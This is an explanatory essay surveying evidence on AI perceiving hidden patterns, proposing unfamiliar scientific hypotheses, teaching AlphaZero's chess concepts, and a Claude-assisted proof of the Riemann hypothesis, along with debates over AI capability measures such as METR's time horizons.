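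One trial did find fewer deaths, with an AI that uses ECGs to predict patients' risk of death. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) covers 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. In the alert group, doctors received a warning when the AI rated a patient's risk as high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The true effect could be close to zero, since the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.70 to 0.99. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which may explain the lower death rate, though this is unproven. A doctor can respond to such a warning within hours, whereas a diagnosis of a weak heart may only start years of treatment.

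### A night of sleep in 23 channels

A sleep clinic can record brain waves, eye movements, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing through the night. Specialists know each of these signals, but nobody can follow all of them for eight hours and relate every change to every other. Clinicians often reduce the night to one figure, the number of times per hour that breathing stops or becomes shallow. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* says this figure captures "only a narrow slice of sleep physiology" and presents an AI model that uses more of the recording.

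Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained a model called SleepFM on more than 585,000 hours of sleep recordings from about 65,000 people. A person watching eight hours a day would need 200 years to get through them. Each recording had up to 23 channels. In pretraining, which required no labels, the model learned to match its summary of one type of signal, such as breathing, with its summaries of the others from the same stretch of the night. A smaller network then learned from health records which summaries tended to come before which diseases.

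Thapa and colleagues tested the model on 1,041 conditions. For 130 of them, it scored at least 0.75 on the C-index, which resembles AUC but also accounts for when people fall ill. It scored 0.85 for dementia and 0.84 for death from any cause. A model given only each person's age, sex, body-mass index and race scored 0.79 for death, so most of that performance did not require a sleep recording.

They also trained a network of the same design directly on the recordings, without pretraining. This makes it possible to separate the sensors' contribution from the AI method's. The table gives the average AUC for predicting whether people would receive a diagnosis within six years.

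| Type of disease | Personal details only | Sleep signals, age and sex, no pretraining | SleepFM with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neurological** | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| **Mental** | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| **Circulatory** | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| **Cancers and other tumours** | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Without pretraining, 23 channels of data added almost nothing to what a few facts from a form provided. The recordings contained the information, but extracting it required a better training method. Pretraining also used recordings from other clinics, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Combining all the types of signal worked best, as one would expect if part of the pattern lies in the relations between them.

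SleepFM's forecasts are less impressive than they sound. A disease counted as a future one if it first appeared in a patient's records more than seven days after the sleep study, so some patients may already have been ill without a diagnosis. Most patients had also gone to a sleep clinic because someone suspected a problem, so the model may do worse in the general population. No trial has yet shown that such predictions help people live longer or better.

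### Names in elephant calls

Elephants communicate partly through low rumbles whose deepest frequencies humans cannot hear. Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, used machine learning to test whether these rumbles include something like names. They had 469 recorded calls from Kenya and knew from observation which elephant each call was for. Their model identified the intended recipient from sound alone for 27.5% of the calls, compared with about 8% when given meaningless data.

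The AI's contribution was to find a weak pattern across many features of each elephant rumble. A good microphone was also essential, because it captured sound that people can't hear, but recordings of rumbles had existed for decades, and anyone could speed them up to make them audible.

The researchers then tested the result without having to hear the pattern themselves, by playing recordings to 17 elephants. The elephants approached the loudspeaker and called back sooner when the original call had been for them. This is much stronger evidence than the model's score, because the elephants could not have relied on quirks in the researchers' data. But Pardo and colleagues could not isolate the part of a rumble that works as a name, so nobody can yet use the discovery to call an elephant by a name they choose.

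### Cues that nobody wanted the model to use

A model that finds patterns people can't see may also rely on ones they would forbid. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. The networks scored AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, even when the images came from hospitals whose data was not used in training.

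Gichoya and colleagues could not find the cue that lets networks identify a patient's race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The networks even worked on images filtered so heavily that a person could not make out any anatomy. The researchers acknowledge that a combination of known differences might still explain part of the result.

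A model for detecting disease might use race without anyone knowing, which could do harm even though predicting race on request does no harm in itself. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race, leaving the rest unchanged. It scored 0.86. The network had therefore picked up information about race while learning to detect disease, though this doesn't prove that its diagnoses depended on that information. The possibility is serious because models that read chest X-rays have systematically missed disease in Black patients, as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* notes.

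Other kinds of data carry the same risk. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Ultrasound videos of the heart may be an exception. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex well from these videos but predicted race poorly, particularly at a new hospital. Any success with race seemed to come from other differences between the groups of patients in the data.

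Many misleading cues are unrelated to the patient's body. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for finding such cues, lists cases in which hip fractures could be predicted from the scanner's model and networks relied on rulers or chest drains in the image. Doctors insert chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a network that learns to recognise the drain will score well on patients who have already been treated and miss those who still need treatment.

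A radiologist can spot a visible cue such as a drain, but not one that people cannot perceive. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model misclassified every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the images. Having people check one scan at a time therefore offers little protection. A hospital could still discover the problem by comparing the model's error rates across racial groups, if it recorded patients' race and eventually learned the right diagnoses.

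People can usually check a hidden pattern only if they have another way to find the answer. An ultrasound scan can confirm or reject an ECG alert within days. A prediction of dementia may take six years to check, and if no other instrument or later event ever provides the answer, nobody can distinguish a discovery from a fluke. But findings that are easier to check tend to be less new. Doctors could already detect a weak heart with ultrasound, so AI adds a cheaper way to decide whom to scan.

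### Giving general AI the same sensors

Someone who expects AI to outdo people at nearly everything can accept all of this evidence. If a specialised network can learn to read retinas, engineers could presumably give a general system the same camera and patient records. It could also run the specialised network as a tool, as a person uses a calculator. Superhuman perception is therefore no argument against AGI, since a machine that could do everything people do and also see infrared light would be more general than a person.

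SleepFM offers some small-scale evidence that generality helps. Pretraining on many signals produced better predictions than training the same kind of network directly on disease, although specialised programs still identified sleep stages better than SleepFM on some outside data. But SleepFM is general only within sleep recordings, so it is weak evidence about whether one system could read sleep, X-rays and elephant calls equally well. However well a general system reasons, it will probably also need thousands of ECGs matched with ultrasound results before it can recognise a weak heart, and hospitals hold those records.

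The objection refutes the argument that superhuman perception is a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive. It doesn't answer the claim that AI is worth most in perception, because where AI is most valuable is a separate question from whether AGI will arrive. Suppose a hospital has an AGI and can use it either to write letters or to look for weak hearts in ECGs that it already takes. To choose, the hospital needs to know what the letters cost and how much early treatment helps its patients. Whether one system could do both jobs doesn't affect the choice.

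However, AGI would undermine the claim that this kind of AI has nobody to displace. A specialised ECG network flags a patient and leaves the scan, diagnosis and treatment to people, so the alerts in Taiwan sent more patients to cardiologists. A general system that found the same weak heart might also be able to do the cardiologist's work.

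## AI for hypotheses that people would not consider

People can miss a discovery even when all the evidence for it is in print. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's disorder, in which the fingers turn cold and numb, to thick blood. Others showed that fish oil makes blood less thick. He suggested that fish oil might relieve the symptoms, and later experiments supported him. The idea was simple, but nobody who worked on Raynaud's disorder had reason to read about fish oil.

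In *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, Sourati and Evans (2021) tried to automate what Swanson had done by reading. Their AI looks for hypotheses they call "alien", which seem scientifically promising but are unlikely to occur to existing researchers. They argue that AI competes with scientists instead of complementing them when it proposes what they would soon have proposed anyway.

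The argument for hypotheses that people would not consider depends on how much time a discovery saves. Suppose an AI predicts what scientists will try next and lists ten drugs, of which three work. If others would have found those three within two years, the list saves at most six years in total. Now suppose the AI lists ten drugs that people would not consider, and only one works, but nobody would have found it for 15 years. The second list is worth more despite having a third of the success rate, though it would be worth nothing if none of its drugs worked.

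### How the algorithm works

*Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (Sourati and Evans, 2022) describes an algorithm that proposes hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs a material with a property, such as a compound with thermoelectricity (turning a difference in temperature into a voltage) or an existing drug with a disease it might treat. Sourati and Evans used about 1.5 million articles on inorganic materials and a medical database of more than 28 million. For most properties, they gave the algorithm only articles published before 2001, so that they could compare its proposals with later research.

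The algorithm first scores how plausible each pair is. A program called word2vec learns a list of numbers, or vector, for every word by practising at predicting which words appear near each other. Words that turn up in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. If **u** is the vector for a material and **v** the vector for a property, their similarity is

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u**·**v** / (|**u**| |**v**|),

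which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A compound can score well for thermoelectricity without ever having appeared beside the word, because articles describe it in the same terms as known thermoelectric materials.

Next, the algorithm estimates how easily existing experts could make the connection. It builds a hypergraph, a network in which each paper joins its authors and the materials and properties it mentions. If a chemist has written one paper on thermoelectricity and another on a certain compound, the compound is only two steps from thermoelectricity, and the chemist could easily connect them. A compound that only distant specialists study may be many steps from thermoelectricity, or not connected to it at all.

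Similarities and step counts are on different scales, so the algorithm ranks all the materials on each measure and converts the ranks into scores with the same average and spread. If *p* is a material's plausibility score and *a* its distance score, its final score is

*s* = *βa* + (1 − |*β*|)*p*.

The coefficient *β* ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, only plausibility counts, as in earlier programs that searched the literature. With negative values, the program imitates the experts by favouring materials close to them, and with positive values it favours materials far from them. At −1 and 1, plausibility no longer counts.

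With three materials, the converted scores on each measure are 1, 0 and −1. Suppose material A is the most plausible and the closest to existing experts, B is moderately plausible and the furthest from them, and C is the least plausible and in between on distance.

| Material | Plausibility *p* | Distance *a* | Final score at *β* = 0 | Final score at *β* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
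| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **C** | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |

A ranks first at *β* = 0, but B ranks above it when *β* is greater than one third. At *β* = 1, even C would rank above A, although C has no support in the literature.

### Whether the network captures what scientists think of

To avoid hypotheses that scientists would consider, the network must be able to predict them. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, tested whether a similar network could predict what scientists would do. Using papers published before 2020, it picked 50 existing drugs and vaccines that researchers might try against COVID-19. Within a year, 36% to 38% of them were in clinical trials, depending on the version of the method, compared with 10% of the picks from a program that used only the text of papers. The network could also predict who would make a discovery.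 Of the 50 researchers it rated most likely to report new thermoelectric materials, 40% on average did so within a year.

Entry into a trial is the right measure here because it shows that scientists thought of a drug, even though it doesn't show that the drug works. However, these predictions came from random walks through the network, while the algorithm that avoids experts uses shortest distance, a cruder measure, so the predictions' success only indirectly supports that algorithm.

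### Waiting times and simulated quality

Sourati and Evans generated 50 hypotheses for each property at each of several values of *β* and checked how long scientists took to publish them. The average wait rose markedly with *β* for all three energy-related properties, for COVID-19 and for 70% of the other diseases. These averages include only hypotheses that somebody eventually published. For COVID-19, researchers had published none of the hypotheses with *β* above 0.4 by the end of the study period. For the materials, "publishing" a hypothesis means only that an article mentioned the compound and the property together for the first time.

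Most of the strongly alien hypotheses were not published during the study, so Sourati and Evans used simulations to judge their quality. For thermoelectricity, they used physicists' calculations of the power factor, which partly determines how well a material converts heat into electricity. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's target proteins are to the disease's proteins in a map of protein interactions. As *β* rose, the share of hypotheses that scientists later published fell quickly, but the average simulated score did not drop sharply until about *β* = 0.4.

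The average hides large differences between diseases, as the four examples here show. For most of the 176 diseases with simulated scores, the score was already lower at *β* = 0.2 than at 0, though usually not by much.

| Disease | Share later published at *β* = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | Simulated score at *β* = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alopecia (hair loss)** | 37%, 26%, 25% | 0.152, 0.165, 0.200 |
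| **Malaria** | 7%, 4%, 0% | 0.241, 0.220, 0.129 |
| **Glioma (a brain tumour)** | 35%, 30%, 28% | 0.223, 0.152, −0.002 |
| **Hypertension** | 3%, 5%, 9% | 0.553, 0.490, 0.361 |

For alopecia, the proposals became less familiar and better, as Sourati and Evans had hoped. The opposite happened for hypertension, where the proposals got worse and scientists published more of them.

To find the best *β*, Sourati and Evans estimated the chance that a hypothesis is both plausible and unpublished. They count a material as plausible if its simulated score is above the average for materials that scientists have published on. Suppose that at *β* = 0, 70% of hypotheses stay unpublished and half of those are plausible, so 35% meet both conditions. If a *β* of 0.25 raises the unpublished share to 85% and lowers the plausible share only to 48%, about 41% meet both. If a *β* of 0.6 leaves 98% unpublished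 but only a fifth of them plausible, fewer than 20% meet both. In the real data, the best value varied by property, but the most consistently promising range was 0.2 to 0.3, which mildly favors unfamiliar hypotheses while still giving most of the weight to plausibility.

### What the simulations leave open

Sourati and Evans call their simulations a conservative test because they rest on accepted theory and could miss a material whose value the theory doesn't predict. But the simulations can also overrate candidates. A drug that acts on the right proteins may act on them in the wrong direction, or only at a harmful dose. And where a good simulation exists, a laboratory could rank candidates by simulated score without the algorithm. The algorithm would be most useful for properties that nobody can simulate, but for those properties the simulations provide no evidence that its suggestions are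 good.

An unpublished hypothesis may also be unpublished for good reason. Scientists may know that a compound is poisonous or too expensive, or they may have tried it and never reported the failure. In a network of published papers, such a compound looks the same as one that everybody overlooked. Sourati and Evans suggest adding this "negative knowledge" of what researchers already know to be false. For a more direct test, researchers could take 50 hypotheses generated at *β* = 0.25 and 50 at *β* = 0, test them all in the laboratory without knowing which were which, and count the successes in each group.

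### A follow-up in AI research

AI research suits such a test because many of its experiments need only a computer. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to 16,068 papers about large language models. They used a language model to break each paper into short statements of method, then grouped these into 273 recurring "idea atoms". One network learned which atoms plausibly belong together in a paper. Another learned which atoms tend to appear in the same researcher's work, which shows whether any community could easily come up with a given combination. They replaced Sourati and Evans's distance measure because AI researchers publish so widely that almost any two atoms are within two steps of each other.

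In the most informative test by Artiles and colleagues, the system used only papers from before 2025 to rank 1.14 million combinations of three atoms. Its *β* runs from 0 (only coherence counts) to 1 (only unfamiliarity counts). The researchers compared the top 10,000 combinations with the 2,424 that appeared in papers in 2025. Some of the combinations the system found were strictly new, meaning that no earlier paper had contained all three atoms.

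| Weight on unfamiliarity | 2025 combinations found | Strictly new ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Random choice (expected)** | 21 | 12 |
| ***β* = 0** | 762 | 29 |
| ***β* = 0.4** | 453 | 40 |
| ***β* = 0.6** | 31 | 16 |
| ***β* = 0.9** | 0 | 0 |

The system found more of the new combinations when given a moderate preference for unfamiliar ideas, a small but real success. But every hit is an idea that people had within a year without the system's help. An idea that nobody would have had for decades would not count as a hit, so the test provides little evidence about high values of *β*. Artiles and colleagues accept that a proper test would take years.

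Their evidence on quality is weaker. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up ideas from four methods in the same way, and ten raters with postgraduate degrees each scored one idea from each method. The alien ideas and Claude's own tied at 4.03. Random combinations scored 3.75, slightly above the ideas that Google's Gemini chose, so either the choice of atoms mattered little or the sample was too small to show its effect. Artiles and colleagues also had an automated system run small experiments on 40 ideas and write reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the reports and ranked the alien ideas highest on average, with Claude's not far behind. In a check on ten pairs of reports, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. The company that paid for the work sells tools for finding research ideas, and two of the researchers founded it.

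The alien ideas were clearly more varied than Claude's. When Artiles and colleagues asked Claude 300 separate times for a novel combination, it produced about 57 distinct ideas, compared with 225 for the alien method. Asking Claude for all 300 at once raised its total to 198, closing most of the gap. But Claude's ideas still drifted towards fashionable topics during the automated research. Two of its ten ideas were initially about interpreting what happens inside AI models, and eight of the ten final reports were.

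A model that learns from human writing may get better at producing the ideas people would have had anyway, which is a problem for anyone who expects general AI to bring new ideas simply by becoming more capable. General AI might still do more, since it could run the alien method as one of its tools. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a commentary on AI in science, describes AI as most effective, for now, as a tool within research programmes that human scientists design and direct. Somebody also has to screen the proposals, since some combinations may be unexplored because they are dangerous. Artiles and colleagues therefore want a separate safety analysis before anyone applies their method to fields whose results could help cause harm.

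### Unfamiliar ideas and incomprehensible ones

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) gives another reason to want ideas from outside the crowd. Scientists need to know each other's methods to trust each other's results, but as they come to share methods, data and collaborators, they also come to share mistakes. If ten laboratories confirm a finding with the same technique, they may have shown only that the technique produces it. Duede and Evans suggest that AI could restore some of the independence that scientists lose this way, but warn that it will reduce that independence further if every field relies on the same few kinds of model.

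They distinguish two ways an AI's ideas could be alien. A "cultural" alien produces ideas that are unfamiliar but that scientists can understand once they see them. Fish oil for Raynaud's disorder was such an idea, and so is everything Sourati and Evans's algorithm proposes, because each hypothesis only links one material to one property. A "cognitive" alien produces ideas that no person can understand or represent. Their example is a pattern of scientific associations in a thousand dimensions, far beyond the four or so interacting variables that people can follow on a graph.

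An idea people can't understand can still be useful if they can check the result. Doctors could test a mixture of ten drugs in a trial without understanding how the ten interact, and a program can check a formal proof line by line even if it is too long for any person to follow. But without understanding the idea, people can't tell where it stops applying. If the mixture worked in adults, doctors would need another trial to learn whether it works in children, because they couldn't make a reasonable guess without knowing why it works. Duede and Evans likewise expect such ideas to be hard to communicate and generalize.

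So far, the evidence that AI can find good ideas people would not consider covers only unfamiliar ideas, not ideas beyond human comprehension. The boundary between the two may move, because an idea that looks incomprehensible may only lack a good explanation.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. It may therefore have learned concepts that no chess book names. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such concepts and teach them to people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*.

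Inside AlphaZero's network, every chess position becomes a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the positions along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector **v** such that

**v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻

at each step, where **z**⁺ is the list for the preferred line and **z**⁻ the list for a rejected one. Many vectors can satisfy this, so they chose the one that put the least total weight on the numbers, which tends to leave only a few that matter. Such a vector is a candidate concept, something that is more present when AlphaZero likes where the game is going.

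Most vectors of this kind would be useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained a weaker network on positions that illustrated a concept, tested whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions, and used a comparison to check that the concept was responsible. They also removed concepts that already seemed to be present in human games.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

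The smaller gains could easily be luck. If a player solved 16 puzzles in each phase, one more correct answer would add about 6 percentage points. The account of the human experiment also describes no control group, unlike the test with the weaker network. The grandmasters may have got used to the puzzles, or learned that AlphaZero often prefers a strange-looking move, without learning any particular concept. A control group could have studied equally difficult AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts. If that group had improved just as much, the concepts would not have been the reason.

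The study still reasonably demonstrates that people can learn something from the internals of a machine that surpassed them without their help. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn, because the filter discarded whatever the weaker network didn't learn. Chess is also close to the best case for this kind of learning, because grandmasters have spent their lives on the game, every position fits on one board, and AlphaZero is strong enough to give trustworthy answers. A biologist who wanted to learn a concept from a protein model might need months of experiments to find out whether it was right.

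A grandmaster who learned every one of the concepts would still lose to AlphaZero, so if only winning mattered, it would be better to let AlphaZero play. Teaching people the concepts is worth the effort when they still have to make the decisions, have to judge when a machine is wrong, or value understanding for its own sake.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people have never had and that are still to be translated, or they may contain the familiar ones in a form that the researchers'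 method couldn't detect.

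## How far AI outdoes people in late 2026

As with AlphaZero's play, people have trouble following some of AI's mathematics. In November 2026, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with an argument that nobody yet fully understands. A computer can quickly and reliably tell whether a proof is correct or a chess game is won, but most work can't be checked that way. Anyone who expects AI to outdo people at nearly everything has to expect its lead on checkable tasks to spread to tasks that are harder to check, such as choosing a research project, running a small business or driving across an unfamiliar town.

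### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

For any number *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to nearly all complex numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the extended function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how accurately a simple formula can estimate the number of primes. For numbers up to a trillion, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis implies that this is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. It gives a similar guarantee however far one counts.

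On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude in about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Instead of an ordinary paper, he published about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which every step of an argument is explicit enough for a computer to check. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. (Mathlib is the library of mathematics that Lean's users build together.)

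A valid formal proof can still mislead if it proves a slightly different statement from the one claimed. The communities therefore used a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted it. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, assuming ordinary set theory, never to accept a false proof. The file contained no code that could run, so nothing malicious in the original could have interfered with the checkers.

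Others repeated parts of this work. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes checks documented by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, including a rebuild on an isolated computer that matched all 61.5 billion bytes of the original file. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo also replicated the verification and found no errors. The proof could be wrong only if several independent programs shared the same undetected fault.

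The mathematician Daniel Litt considers the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis very likely correct but says no human understands it yet. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he published before mastering much of the mathematics around his own argument. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

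Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. That is still very long, but a team of specialists could conceivably work through it. The Clay Mathematics Institute normally waits at least two years after publication before awarding its $1 million prize, and it requires that mathematicians generally accept the result. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from before AI, and the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the prize.

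### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge's letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in part, is the fullest account of who did what (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a "toy" problem. He then identified the corresponding situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

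One example concerns a version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved long ago for function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A proof by Sergei Stepanov relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Differentiation detects multiplicity, but nobody can differentiate a whole number in the usual sense. Claude suggested imitating differentiation with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and made the chain as long as √*X* for a sum over numbers up to *X*. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

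The Lean code can't confirm this division of labour because it contains only the finished argument, not the conversations that led to it. Alpöge works for Anthropic and released the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut, timing he called horrible. His employer's interests are a reason for some caution about Claude's share of the credit, but not about the proof, which anyone with enough computing power can check. If his account is accurate, a person and an AI found the proof together, but that doesn't show Claude could have chosen the approach alone.

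A person may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing one without AI, and other mathematicians had seen drafts months earlier. He says the 940-page manuscript is far from ready and has many problems. If he can fix them, he will have shown that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI, although AI proved it first.

The result was one of many. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's models resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for flowing fluids, in September. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster then announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day as the Riemann proof. People still choose many of the problems and approaches, but AI now contributes mathematical ideas that leading specialists had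 failed to find.

### From mathematics to other work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, sees the proof as a sign of danger. People could explain away earlier results by saying AI had solved famous problems that happened to suit it. He says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself.

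Yudkowsky compares the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb. The comparison is alarming because a company that can reach 15% has already done most of the work of reaching weapons grade and can do the rest with the same centrifuges. The methods that train AI on testable problems may not work the same way on problems without a test. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that they work on AI research, after which better AI might find other methods.

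Kai Williams of Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that the intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. He doesn't claim to know which is true. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports his caution, because the three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools, perhaps because companies hadn't concentrated on training them to work that way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic also came from well-specified tests.

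A wedding is hard to test because the couple may not know what they want until they see it, and the planner gets only one attempt.

### METR's longer and more open tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time, one can write the chance of success as

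*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 16-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours, and it can't necessarily do every job of that length.

On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann announcement, METR updated its time-horizon chart (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that leave more decisions to the model. It found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. On the original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, a rate of eightfold growth a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI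 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

METR also tried to test judgment. In one task that Newsroom America describes, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

METR's staff know this kind of work well, so their low opinion of the designs is worth taking seriously. But they are a small group, and what counts as a good evaluation is partly a matter of taste. METR also rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. Presumably a design can meet that standard without anyone at METR wanting to use it.

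Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A researcher may need an hour to read one proposed evaluation and decide whether it would reveal anything.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often AI agents succeed at work that its own researchers want done. Agents are models that use software tools and carry out many steps by themselves. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), from March to October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

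The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models for users. Finding out whether such code stays fast and stable across thousands of machines can take days, whereas testing whether a function returns the right answer takes seconds. This may explain why the agents did worst at writing code, even though code is the usual example of a task that is easy to check. Some of the difference may also come from the length of the jobs.

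OpenAI's researchers value the agents despite these failures. In a survey, they said what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that an assistant that fails half the time can still be very useful to someone who can tell when it has failed.

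### Why the measures disagree

Naam thinks the charts that forecasters rely on are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task on which current models succeed four times out of five, is 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates that convert benchmark scores into METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

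The choice of success rate explains some of the apparent conflict between METR's optimistic figures and his. In METR's formula with *k* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of under ten minutes. A mathematician may be happy with a method that works one time in a hundred, because a checker will find the attempt that worked, but a hospital could not use an AI that gave patients the right dose only half the time.

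The same formula gives a rough idea of what changed at OpenAI. If the shorter tasks typically take 2.8 hours and the longer ones 5.7 hours (the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale), each month's two success rates determine *h* and *k*.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Success on tasks of 2–4 hours** | 23% | 46% |
| **Success on tasks of 4–8 hours** | 13% | 35% |
| **Calculated 50% horizon** | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
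| **Calculated 80% horizon** | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. A curve of this kind can always be made to fit two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so the exact values are unreliable. But they show how METR's followers can see rapid growth where Naam sees very little. An agent can improve greatly at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones if it fails at the short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or broken tools.

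The human times are another source of disagreement. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, but an expert who knows the particular system might need only a tenth as long. A model that completes a "ten-hour" task may be doing what a company's own engineer does in an hour. Naam acknowledges this, but a tenfold correction still leaves gaps of about three and four times.

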